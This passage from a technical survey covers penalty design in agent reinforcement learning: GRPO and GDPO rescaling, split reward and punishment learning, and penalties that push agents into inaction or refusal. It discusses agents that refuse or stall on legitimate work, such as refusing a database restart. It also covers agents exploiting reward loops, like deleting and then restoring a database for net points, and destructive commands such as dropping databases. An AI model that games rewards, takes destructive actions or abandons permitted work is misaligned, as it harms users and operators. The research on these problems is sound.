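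GDPO standardises each reward within the group, then adds the results. It then rescales the sums over the whole training batch, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger. In the example, the totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41 before this batch rescaling.

This can help with violations. Suppose that an attempt earns 1 for finishing its task and 1 for keeping a rule, and that eight attempts turn out as follows:

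| Attempts | Total reward | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two finished the task and kept the rule | 2 | +1.73 | +1.67 |
| One finished the task but broke the rule | 1 | −0.58 | −1.35 |
| Five kept the rule but didn't finish | 1 | −0.58 | −0.40 |

GRPO treats the violation and the unfinished tasks alike, while GDPO discourages the violation more than three times as strongly.

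*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captions, proves the general version of this problem. An attempt with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_K$ and weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$ has the total $s = \sum_k w_k r_k$. If the other attempts are held fixed, the group's mean and standard deviation and the attempt's own advantage depend on this attempt only through $s$. Every combination of rewards with the same weighted sum therefore gets the same advantage. At a penalty of 50, the 99-task session with a deletion still ties with a clean 49-task session.

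These two sessions tie because of the addition, so omitting the division would not separate them. GDPO can also produce ties, because it still gives each attempt a single number. For example, if three attempts have rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one measure and (0, 0, 1) on the other, the standardised rewards are opposites, and with equal weights they add up to zero for every attempt. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO separates these attempts.

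### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming. For tool calling, they rewarded correct calls and correctly formatted output. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO. The share of correctly formatted outputs was 80.7% under GDPO and 76.3% under GRPO.

In mathematics, models earned one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, a 1.5-billion-parameter model got 29.8% right before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO also reduced the share of answers that exceeded the length limit from 91.5% to 6.5%. In programming with two rewards, the pass rate on test cases was 1 to 3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. With a third reward for running without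 errors, the pass rates were similar and GDPO produced fewer bugs.

These results favour GDPO for rewards with a small fixed range, such as correctness and length. None of the experiments included a rare penalty far larger than the other rewards.

### Why separate rescaling does not restore severity

GDPO rescales the harm score too, so the square-root limit applies to it directly. The strength of the signal depends on how unusual the violation is within the group. If one session in eight deletes the database and the others cause no harm, the harm part of its advantage is −2.65, whatever the size of the penalty. If four of the eight delete it, each of those four gets −1.

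A severe violation can also hide a minor one. Suppose one session has a harm score of −1,000, another has −1 and the other six have 0. After rescaling, the severe violation gets −2.65, the minor one +0.375 and the harmless sessions +0.378, so the minor violation is rewarded almost as much as harmless conduct.

Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, give a formula for this effect. They trained a controller for a hybrid truck that balances fuel use, battery wear and emissions. If a designer gives objective $i$ the weight $w_i$ and its scores have a standard deviation of $s_i$ within the group, separate rescaling replaces the weight with

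$$\tilde{w}_i \propto \frac{w_i}{s_i}$$

Multiplying the penalty for a deletion by 1,000 also multiplies the spread of the harm scores by 1,000, which reduces the effective weight on harm by the same factor. Rownak and colleagues prove that adding the weighted costs before rescaling preserves the designer's weights. But the shared divisor still grows with the penalty, so the deletion's total advantage cannot fall below −2.65.

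Preserving those weights helps only if the original scales make sense. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models on two rewards, one for agreement among answers and one for the model's confidence. When they added the rewards before rescaling, the confidence reward had about ten times as much influence on the updates because of its scale, and accuracy fell. Rescaling each reward separately reduced this imbalance, but without another safeguard the model still deteriorated around step 240.

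GDPO applies the designer's weights after the separate rescaling, so a weight of 20 on harm makes harm count 20 times as much. But that weight multiplies the signal for minor and severe violations equally. A designer could give deletions their own score with a weight of 20 and minor violations another with a weight of 1. A lone deletion would then get −53 and a lone minor violation −2.65, before the batch step divides both by the same number. This restores the difference between the two classes, but not the difference between one deletion and ten. *RLVP* normalises outcomes and bad actions in two separate channels, and it has the same limitation if all bad actions share one channel.

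Weights don't always have the intended effect, either. In the mathematics experiments, Liu and colleagues lowered the length reward's weight to 0.75 and then to 0.5, but this hardly changed how often the models exceeded the length limit, because the length reward was much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

### Other ways to choose the scale

A designer can leave out the division altogether, or divide by the standard deviation over the whole batch. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) does the latter, using one common scale for all the rewards in order to preserve their relative sizes. Suppose a batch contains 64 groups of eight sessions, ordinary scores have a standard deviation of 1, and one session deletes the database. If the algorithm still subtracts each group's own mean, the advantages are:

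| Divisor | Deletion, penalty 10 | Deletion, penalty 10,000 | Good session in another group, penalty 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's standard deviation | −2.5 | −2.6 | +1 |
| None | −8.8 | −8,750 | +1 |
| The batch's standard deviation | −8.1 | −21 | +0.002 |

Without a divisor, the penalty keeps its full size, but a single deletion can dominate the whole update. Training code often limits the total size of an update, which would shrink the contribution of every other session too. Dividing over the batch preserves some of the difference in severity, but with a huge penalty the agent learns almost nothing from the other 63 groups. A penalty of 10 avoids this and already produces a much stronger signal than under GRPO, so a moderate penalty works better with this method.

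The evidence on stability is mixed. When Liu and colleagues left out the division in the tool-calling task, accuracy was only slightly lower than under GRPO, but none of the outputs had the correct format. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that leaving out the division improved results when a reward model gave the scores and made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. When all the answers in a group are about equally good, their scores differ mainly because of noise, and the division enlarges that noise. The division would do the same to a cost model's scores for eight harmless sessions, and a high weight on harm would enlarge the noise further.

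*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) instead calculates the mean and standard deviation of each reward once and keeps them fixed for the rest of training. With a fixed divisor, a penalty of 10,000 stays 1,000 times as large as a penalty of 10. But a sample collected before training may contain no deletions, which would make the standard deviation zero. For rare disasters, the designer would have to choose the divisor by hand, which amounts to choosing the penalty.

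### Equal weights with unequal effects

The scores can distort severity even before this rescaling. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that judge answers against a list of criteria. The score for each criterion is the judge's log-probability of "yes" minus its log-probability of "no". A criterion's gain is the difference between the average score of answers that meet it and the average score of those that don't. With equal weights, a criterion with twice the gain of another has twice the influence on the total.

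With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains in one dataset averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9. A criterion one standard deviation above the average therefore counts about 2.5 times as much as one the same distance below it. If the judge is this much more decisive about whether a report is well formatted than about whether the database is intact, bad formatting could lower the total more than a deletion, even if the weight of the database criterion were doubled.

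Fan and colleagues tried to equalise the gains, which they calculated from the correct verdicts. The share of groups in which the judge ranked every answer correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a criterion's small gain also enlarges that criterion's errors.

They had more success with clipping. Their method estimates a typical low score and a typical high score from each group and clips scores outside that range, which limits how much any one criterion can separate two answers. It ranked answers better than the methods they compared it with, but they defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria an answer meets, so "database intact" counts no more than "well formatted". As in the Atari games, clipping works well when the number of successes is what matters. A designer who wants a deletion to count for more still has to give it a larger weight.

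## Learning from reward and from punishment separately

GRPO divides scores by the standard deviation, which changes the size of a penalty. It also subtracts the mean, which can change a score's sign, so a session with 60 completed tasks and no damage counts as a negative example in a group that averages 70.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, note that when a reward model supplies the scores, subtracting the batch mean can turn a good answer into a negative example, because the sign of its score then depends on the rest of the batch. If a right answer earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the mean lies between the two, so subtracting it never turns a right answer into a negative example.

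Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change an agent's average update, but it can change whether a single update strengthens or weakens an action. Suppose an agent picks action A, worth 1, half the time and action B, worth 3, the other half. Without a baseline, training strengthens whichever action the agent took, but B three times as much. With a baseline of 2, training weakens A when the agent takes A, and strengthens B by the same amount when it takes B.

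### A constant added to every step

In an endless task with a discount factor $\gamma$, adding a constant $k$ to the reward for every step adds $k/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy. The best policy therefore stays the same, even if $k$ makes every penalty positive.

The constant can change the best policy if the agent can end the run early. Suppose the operations agent has finished its work and can either close the session, which earns 5 points, or run another status check, which loses 1 point. The session lasts at most 20 steps.

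| Behaviour | Return | Return with 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|
| Close the session at once | 5 | 7 |
| Run 19 checks, then close | −14 | 26 |

Without discounting, the constant adds $k$ times the length of the run. The longer run here has 19 more steps and returns 19 points less, so any constant above 1 makes it the better choice. A negative constant favours short runs, including those that a crash or a violation cuts short. A designer can avoid both effects by also adding the constant for each unused step after the agent stops. In GRPO, a constant added to each attempt's total score cancels out, but a constant added at each step doesn't if the attempts differ in length.

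An algorithm that sums all rewards has no fixed boundary between reward and punishment, but one that learns from the two separately needs a boundary, usually at zero. If a designer adds 1 to every reward, a collision that used to score −0.5 scores +0.5, and the algorithm that learns separately treats the collision as a reward.

### What a single estimate can confuse

Some researchers have agents learn about reward and punishment separately because a single estimate can mistake the absence of one for the other. *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (Connor and Trappenberg, 2013) gives an example. One signal predicts a reward of 1. When a second signal appears with it, no reward follows. A linear model fits these observations by giving the first signal a value of 1 and the second a value of −1. If the second signal then appears alone, the model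 predicts a punishment, although that signal has only ever cancelled a reward.

For the operations agent, an alarm might predict a penalty and a maintenance notice might cancel it. A model with one value could then learn that maintenance notices are good in themselves.

Connor and Trappenberg train one model to predict reward and another to predict punishment. Neither can predict less than zero, and the agent subtracts the predicted punishment from the predicted reward. A signal that cancels an expected reward can then lower the predicted reward to zero but can't create a punishment. In a simulation with 50 training examples, this arrangement made much smaller errors than standard models when the data included few cases of the cancelling signal on its own. Standard models also learned to tell a cancelled reward from a punishment when they had enough such cases. The simulation tested only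 predictions, not choices of action.

### Split Q-learning

Q-learning is a standard way to learn estimates of future reward, $Q(s,a)$, like those that the lexicographic agents kept for each objective. In Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020), *A Story of Two Streams*, the agent keeps one estimate for gains and another for losses. After a step with gain $r^+$ and loss $r^-$ that leads to state $s'$, the estimate for gains becomes

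$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow m_+ Q^+(s,a) + \alpha\left[w_+ r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a') - Q^+(s,a)\right]$$

The estimate for losses, $Q^-$, follows the same rule with its own weight $w_-$ and memory $m_-$. The weight determines how much a new gain or loss counts, and the memory determines how much of the old estimate is kept. The learning rate $\alpha$ shrinks as the agent repeats an action. The agent adds the two estimates for each action and chooses the action with the highest total.

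Lin and colleagues named several settings after psychiatric and neurological disorders, but warned that the settings don't capture those disorders accurately. In the "addiction" setting, the agent keeps all its memory of gains but only half its memory of losses. This makes it underestimate losses more over time. After 100 tries of an action, the learning rate is about 0.025, and with a memory of 0.5 the estimated loss settles at about 5% of its true size.

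They tested this on the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychology experiment with four decks of cards. Cards from the two bad decks win 100 and lose 125 on average, while cards from the two good decks win 50 and lose 25. When losses count at only 5% of their size, the bad decks look almost twice as good as the good ones, and the "addiction" agent did keep choosing them. The two agents that earned the most gave losses more weight relative to gains.

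Even with every weight and memory at 1, the split agent differs from an ordinary one. Suppose that in the next state it can take a risky action with a gain of 99 and a loss of 1,000, or do nothing, with no gain or loss. The update combines the largest gain, 99, with the smallest loss, 0, and so credits the state with 99, although no action earns 99 without the loss. The agent approaches the state for that 99, but once there it compares totals of −901 and 0 and does nothing.

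Ordinary Q-learning beat the standard split agent in 63 of 100 randomly generated gambling problems, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the split models consistently did better. In Pac-Man, however, the split agent scored higher than ordinary Q-learning, both with fixed rewards and when the researchers switched off, enlarged or reversed the gains or losses every ten rounds. Separate estimates probably help most when only one kind of feedback changes.

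### MaxPain and the worst next action

MaxPain, which Elfwing and Seymour introduced in *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots* (2017), uses a different update for punishment. The gain estimate assumes that the agent will take the best next action, as in Q-learning, while the punishment estimate assumes the worst:

$$Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow Q^-(s,a) + \alpha\left[r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a') - Q^-(s,a)\right]$$

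If a robot can hit a wall from some position and receive a punishment of 1,000, an ordinary estimate still rates that position as safe, because the robot can turn away. With $\gamma = 0.9$, MaxPain assigns −900 to a move into that position and −810 to a move one step earlier. The punishment spreads outward from the wall, so the robot learns to keep its distance. This is useful early in training, when a robot still makes many mistakes. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* suggests that a separate punishment system could also set a lower bound on losses.

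The worst-case estimate would work less well for the operations agent, which could delete the database at almost any step. Deleting it scores −1,000 at once. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a harmless command scores −900, because the agent could still delete the database on the next step. The two actions differ by only 100 in the punishment estimate, compared with 1,000 in an ordinary one. At $\gamma = 0.99$, their punishment estimates differ by only 10. A maze doesn't have this problem, because most positions are away from the walls.

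*Safe Learning in Humans and Machines* (Mahajan, 2025) identifies a trade-off between safety and efficiency in methods that combine several value estimates.

An agent that has learned to avoid punishment collects few examples of it. The method in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy* (2024) therefore stores experience in two collections, one for estimating reward and one for estimating punishment. An action goes to the punishment collection if the "pain-seeking" policy, which favours the most punishing actions, was more likely to choose it than the goal-seeking policy was. The method performed better than those it was compared with in simulated mazes with a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

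### Letting each estimate influence the other

In these methods the two estimates mostly meet when the agent chooses an action. Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, let them interact during learning as well. The target for the gain estimate is

$$y^+ = r^+ + \frac{\gamma}{\eta}\log\sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{avoid}}(a' \mid s')\, e^{\eta Q^+(s',a')}$$

where $\pi_{\text{avoid}}$ is a policy that avoids punishment. The target for the punishment estimate has the same form, with the goal-seeking policy in place of $\pi_{\text{avoid}}$ and a negative $\eta$. Each estimate then moves towards its target at its own learning rate.

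The parameter $\eta$ determines how far the avoiding policy can reduce a predicted gain. Suppose one next action has a predicted gain of 1 and another has a predicted gain of 0, but the avoiding policy would choose the first only 10% of the time. With $\eta = 1$, the logarithmic term divided by $\eta$ is 0.16, so the avoiding policy removes most of the gain. With $\eta = 10$, the result is 0.77. As $\eta$ grows, it approaches 1, as in MaxPain.

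To choose actions while learning, the basic method mixes the two policies' probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w\,\pi_{\text{goal}}(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,\pi_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)$$

Under this mixture, neither policy can rule out an action on its own. If $w = 0.5$ and the goal-seeking policy is certain to choose a dangerous action, the agent chooses it at least half the time, however strongly the other policy avoids it. For their robot, Wang and Uchibe combined the value estimates instead of the probabilities.

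They first used small grid mazes, with +1 for the goal and −0.1 for a collision. Both policies became overconfident early in training, and information about punishment failed to spread. Mixing each policy with a random one reduced the problem. They then trained a simulated TurtleBot3 with a camera and a laser scanner in three mazes, with +5 for the goal and −0.5 for a collision. DQN, the method from the Atari games, took the longest routes and collided most often. The new method's routes were about as efficient as those of the earlier two-estimate version, and its collision rates were steadier, though it learned a little more slowly at first.

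The coupling probably does not explain this advantage. For the robot, Wang and Uchibe set $\eta$ to 1,000 and made each policy 60% random. Even with ten possible actions, the avoiding policy then gives each action at least a 6% chance, so it can lower the gain target by at most 0.003. The goal reward is 5, so the targets are almost the same as MaxPain's. Chance may account for some of the difference, since each method had only five runs.

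Most tests of two-estimate methods use small simulated tasks like these. But in *Weber-Fechner Law in Temporal Difference learning derived from Control as Inference*, Takahashi, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) also taught a real robot to turn a valve. They combined separate reward and punishment estimates with updates whose size depends on the current estimate as well as the error. The robot learned efficiently and succeeded more often.

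A robot can hit a wall many times and continue learning. Wang and Uchibe contrast methods that learn from failures with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent failures. The operations agent could learn from failures only in a simulator, as with Nangue Tasse and colleagues' adaptive penalty, or through a cost model trained on recorded failures.

### Training only on right or only on wrong answers

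For language models, the separation usually concerns whole answers. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on 7,500 mathematics problems, with +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. One version learned only from its right answers and another only from its wrong ones. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved a problem in one attempt, and how often at least one of 256 attempts succeeded:

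| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on wrong answers worked almost as well as GRPO on the first attempt. It also kept the model's ability to find a solution when given many attempts, which training only on right answers reduced. The AIME competition has only 30 problems, so the differences in the last column amount to one to four problems.

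Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at a single token. The model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. If the model chose token $y$ and the answer was right, the update changes the logits in proportion to

$$\Delta z_y \propto 1-\pi_y, \qquad \Delta z_v \propto -\pi_v \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

where $\pi$ is a token's current probability. If the answer was wrong, both signs are reversed. Suppose a model can continue a solution in three ways, two of which are right. One update with a step size of 1 changes their probabilities as follows:

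| Continuation | Before | After penalising the wrong one | After rewarding the first right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 50% | 31.8% | 28.3% |
| First right one | 30% | 42.5% | 56.4% |
| Second right one | 20% | 25.6% | 15.3% |

When a model has two right continuations, penalising a wrong one makes both more likely, but rewarding the right one it chose makes the other less likely. Over many rewarded updates, the model concentrates on the solutions it happened to find first. Rewards also continue to strengthen a solution that already works, whereas penalties stop once the model no longer makes the mistake.

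A penalty moves probability from the penalised action to the alternatives, and more of it goes to those the model already assigns a high probability. This works well if the likely alternatives are good. If the operations agent's second most likely command also destroys data, penalising the first makes the second more likely.

*Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with three models. Training on right answers again narrowed the range of outputs, and it also made responses shorter, while training on wrong answers preserved the range and made responses longer.

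But they found that training needs both right and wrong answers. Training on either kind alone improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B less than training on both, and it damaged a model that had already learned to reason from another model's answers. Qwen3-8B-Base learned to guess without working through the problem when it trained only on right answers, and eventually produced garbled text when it trained only on wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance decline after hundreds of updates on wrong answers alone, so the two studies differ less than their titles suggest. Penalties seem to work well for a limited time on a model that can already produce good alternatives.

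Zhu and colleagues gave right answers a tenth of the weight of wrong ones, while Tang and colleagues got their best results with half the weight. They then improved on those results by temporarily emphasising unlikely tokens in right answers and likely tokens in wrong ones. With this change, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.4% accuracy across five benchmarks, compared with 37.4% using Zhu and colleagues' weighting and 35.0% using GRPO.

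Some wrong answers are more useful for training than others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write convincing solutions with wrong final answers, then using these as the rejected answers in comparisons. This improved models that had already been trained with reinforcement learning, by about 2 points on average for a 7-billion-parameter model. Ordinary wrong answers didn't give consistent improvements.

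None of these experiments involved severe violations. Zhu and colleagues gave every wrong answer −1, whether it contained an arithmetic slip or made no sense. Di and colleagues distinguished wrong answers by how convincing they were, but a convincing mistake isn't necessarily harmful. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test agents. The results support using penalties to preserve variety, but they don't show how to make one violation count for more than another.

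### How people use praise and blame

The sign of feedback can have yet another meaning when a person gives it. In 2008 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced TAMER, a method for training an agent with a person's approval and disapproval. The agent learns to predict how the trainer will judge each action and takes the one it expects the trainer to judge best. It doesn't add up the judgements over time, because a trainer who praises a move has usually already considered where it leads. People used the method to train agents to play Tetris, among other tasks.

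Knox and Stone later studied agents that do add up a trainer's feedback. Trainers tended to give more praise than blame, which is much like adding a positive constant to the reward at every step. In tasks that ended at a goal, agents that gave much weight to future feedback could therefore get more reward by moving in loops than by finishing.

Mark Ho and colleagues studied the trainers in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). In their experiments, people taught a virtual dog to follow a path and stay out of a garden. They mostly used praise and blame to tell the dog which actions were right, and their feedback often contained loops that a reward-maximising learner could exploit.

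Suppose a trainer gives a dog −1 for stepping into the garden, +2 for returning to the path and +5 for reaching home. The trainer means the +2 to show that returning was right. But an agent that sums the feedback gains 1 point every time it leaves the path and comes back. If it can do this more than five times, it gains more from the loop than from going home.

An operations agent could learn the same loop if it lost 100 points for deleting a database and gained 150 for restoring one. Each deletion followed by a repair would gain it 50 points overall. The reward for a repair should therefore never exceed the penalty for the damage, even if a human supervisor would praise a difficult recovery more strongly than they blamed the mistake.

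## When penalties teach an agent to refuse or do nothing

The easiest way for an agent to avoid every penalty is to stop working, since it can't delete a database, for example, if it runs no commands. Whether stopping also gives the highest score depends on how much reward the agent could earn by working.

### The score for doing nothing

A session in which the operations agent does nothing scores 0. If a session of 99 tasks carries a probability $q$ of a deletion, with its penalty $c$, working is worth $99 - qc$ on average. Doing nothing scores higher when

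$$c > \frac{99}{q}$$

The threshold is 99, as before, when the deletion is certain, and 9,900 when the risk is 1%. But the cautious policy completes 40 tasks without any risk, so it always beats doing nothing. Doing nothing scores best only if every other policy the agent could learn has an expected penalty larger than its expected reward.

An agent that can choose among its tasks will decide separately whether to skip each one. If deletion carries a penalty of $c$, a task with a risk $p$ of deletion has an expected reward of $1 - pc$, so the agent earns more by skipping any task whose risk exceeds $1/c$. At $c = 10{,}000$, it would skip even a task with a one in 5,000 risk of deletion.

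False alarms can make doing nothing better than working carefully. If a monitor wrongly reports a deletion on 1% of harmless tasks, a perfectly careful agent earns an average of $1 - 0.01c$ per task, where $c$ is the penalty. If $c$ is above 100, this average is negative and doing nothing is the best policy.

Training can also end in inaction even when a better policy exists. Suppose all eight attempts at a hard task fail, six of them with a violation and two because the agent ran no commands. With one score per attempt, GRPO gives the two idle attempts an advantage of +1.73 and the other six −0.58. A reward for success makes no difference because no attempt succeeded. If the agent later does nothing in every attempt, all the scores are equal, so training has no signal that would lead it to act again.

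### A rule engine and two channels

Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. Their method, RLVP, keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a separately normalised channel for individual actions. A rule engine, written in ordinary code rather than learned, checks each action and the state before it. The engine attaches a penalty $-\lambda$ to the action's tokens if the action breaks a rule, and a credit $+\beta$ if it meets an outstanding obligation, such as checking a precondition.

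The test closest to the operations agent used TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks by running real shell commands inside isolated containers. The engine flagged destructive commands, such as deleting a directory tree or dropping a database. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B five times with each reward:

| Average per run | Outcome reward only | Outcome reward and penalties |
|---|---|---|
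| Violations | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Productive actions | about 4 | about 13 |
| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |

The agent with penalties still did productive work. It committed about one violation for every 20 productive actions, compared with nearly one for every productive action without penalties. But it averaged 0.66 violations per run, or about two destructive commands every three runs, which is too many for a company's live servers.

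Li and Shi describe task success as equal because the difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, but that variation is large enough that a substantial loss could go undetected. On their simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, the agents with penalties kept a high success rate, took about as many actions as before and completed nearly all runs without a violation.

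### Training on penalties alone

Li and Shi isolated this problem in a different experiment. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to prove theorems in Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof. One version received a penalty for each step that Lean rejected, but no reward for progress or a finished proof. Its success fell to essentially zero in all three training runs. Under this reward, a flawless proof scores zero, the same as an empty one, so attempting a proof can only lower the score.

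Three versions with credits but no penalties kept working in every run. A version with both the penalty and a credit for progress collapsed in two runs and reached full success in the third. Proof search is a harsh test for penalties because finding a proof normally involves trying steps that fail, whereas an operations agent never needs to delete the live database.

### Four rules for designing a penalty

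Li and Shi derive four rules from these experiments. One is to penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. If each unproductive step incurs a penalty, the agent can avoid every penalty by taking no steps. The rule holds for steps but is too broad for whole tasks. Subtracting 1 for each unfinished task gives the agent the same incentive to work as adding 1 for each finished task, because the two totals differ only by a constant.

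They also advise keeping the outcome reward as the main reason to act, but this may not prevent inaction when the penalties are badly chosen. In a simulation of airline customer service, training with general rules such as "confirm before calling" led to inaction within a few updates, because the agent could comply by making no risky calls. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures, such as looking up a reservation before changing it, avoided this, but on average the agents did no better than with the outcome reward alone. Elsewhere Li and Shi recommend penalties for rules that don't affect the outcome, which fits poorly with this result. Whether penalties cause inaction probably depends on how easily the agent can find a way to finish the task within the rules.

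Another rule is to pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent also learns what to do instead. But credits can encourage activity that achieves nothing. When software repairs were too hard for an 8-billion-parameter model, credits for editing and testing raised its productive actions from about 1.5 per attempt to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, but it still fixed almost no bugs. In separate file-handling tasks, keeping the extra rewards and penalties for too long made the agent's attempts bloated, so Li and Shi reduce them once the agent complies.

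Finally, the agent must be able to find the compliant action early in training, and the check must be hard to game. In one task, writing to a protected file silently failed unless the agent first read another file and requested access. The agent never tried this sequence, so the credit for it had no effect. After one scripted demonstration, it succeeded on every new task.

Li and Shi also replaced the rule engine with the agent's own model acting as a critic. The critic found every violation, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. Task success was zero, compared with an average of 33% with the rule engine. They call the engine decisive in every training run, but the reported spread matches what one fully successful run and two failures would produce.

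The evidence for RLVP has other limits. Few attempts succeeded on the benchmark with real commands, so it is uncertain whether the penalty would make a more capable agent succeed less often. The penalty experiments on rule-breaking used models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, simulated deployments and handwritten rules. One of the two authors works for Pine AI, which sells agents that make phone calls and handle customer service. A coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under the authors' direction.

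### Refusing harm and abandoning legitimate work

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers wrongly carried refusal over from chatbots to agents. A chatbot prevents harm by declining to write instructions for a weapon, because the harm lies in the text. But whether an agent does harm by deleting an account depends on whether the user authorised the deletion. Refusing a legitimate action can itself cause harm because, in their words, it "strands the user".

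For the operations agent, the damage can be worse than an unfinished task. Suppose it shuts down the database for an upgrade and then refuses to run the restart command because it looks risky. Customers lose service until someone intervenes. A harm score that counts only forbidden actions would still be perfect for this session.

Li and Zhao propose judging an action separately on whether it accomplished what the user wanted, whether it stayed within the authority the user granted, and whether it was free of instructions planted by an attacker. An unnecessary refusal fails the first test, and a needlessly broad deletion fails the second. They call an action aligned only if it passes all three. Used as a training reward, this rule would give an unnecessary refusal the same zero as a destructive act, so a designer would do better to keep the three results separate.

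In an earlier study, models trained to resist planted instructions failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless tasks, compared with 3% for the original model. These models learned from prompts labelled as attacks or harmless, so the result is only indirect evidence about penalties in reinforcement learning.

Li and Zhao conclude that training cannot make an agent's actions safe, because the model's input doesn't include what the user has authorised. This is too strong, since a developer can often state the permissions in the instructions. Shen stated the limit on external calls there, and the model trained with a penalty mostly learned to stay within it. Li and Zhao's alternative, a check outside the model before each action, would still help when the instructions are incomplete.

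*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) measures both kinds of refusal over whole sessions with tools, which average 14.7 turns. In preliminary results for 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest rates of over-refusal (7%) and unsafe completions (2%), and Mistral Large 3 had the highest (33% and 58%).

Safer models are therefore not necessarily more overcautious, at least when the models compared differ in ability. The comparison doesn't show what happens when a developer raises the penalty for one model. The benchmark's categories also fit refusals better than silent stalling, which has no obvious category.

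### Separate limits on harm and refusal

A developer can set one limit on harmful help and another on unnecessary refusals. Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, tried this with a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The training data marked each request as harmful or benign. A scoring model estimated the probability $p_h$ that an answer gave harmful help, the probability $p_r$ that it was a refusal and the probability $p_f$ that it was useful. The basic reward was

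$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - p_h & \text{for harmful requests} \\ 0.65\,p_f + 0.35\,(1-p_r) & \text{for benign requests} \end{cases}$$

Both limits were 10%, and each had its own multiplier, as in Safe RLHF.

At first the refusal limit made the model less safe than it could have been. The scoring model estimated the average probability of refusal on benign requests at 0.18, when the true rate was 0.02. The multiplier settles when the measured rate equals the limit, which was 0.10. With a measurement bias of 0.16, the true rate would have had to be $0.10 - 0.16 = -0.06$, which is impossible. The multiplier therefore kept rising and pushed the model to refuse less, although it already refused very few benign requests.

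Han corrected the scores using a few hundred labelled answers. Standard GRPO would still have cancelled the multiplier when it divided by the group's standard deviation, so Han standardised the reward and the penalties separately before weighting them. The trained models' figures are averages over three runs:

| Method | Harmful help | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO, no limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
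| Two limits, uncorrected scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Two limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| No training, instruction to decline harmful requests | 5.0% | 25% |

The last two rows show that measuring only harm can hide a large difference in refusals. The instructed model was almost as safe as the best trained one, but it refused six times as many benign requests.

The refusal multiplier fell to zero in the successful runs because refusals stayed well below the 10% limit. The reward for useful answers was enough to keep refusals low, so these runs don't show that the limit could restrain a model that had become too cautious. The refusal rates in the table come from only 100 requests, but on a larger set of 400, the best method refused at most 2%. Every request needed a single answer, so the experiment didn't measure stalling or work abandoned halfway.

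A limit on refusals also doesn't catch answers that comply with a request but contain less. In *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a Llama model's answers to ordinary requests averaged 444 tokens before safety training, but 183 and 283 tokens after two training runs. With a helpfulness term in the reward, they averaged 316 and 307. Shorter answers aren't necessarily worse, but a count of refusals wouldn't show that they had become shorter.

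### A price for refusing and the option to ask

A designer can subtract points for each unnecessary refusal instead of setting a limit. SAFE-PRO, a method from *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), does this and also lets the model ask the user a question. In one example, a user shows a picture of bleach and an acidic toilet cleaner and asks for help following the labels. Mixing the two would release toxic gas, so the model asks whether the user intends to use one product or both.

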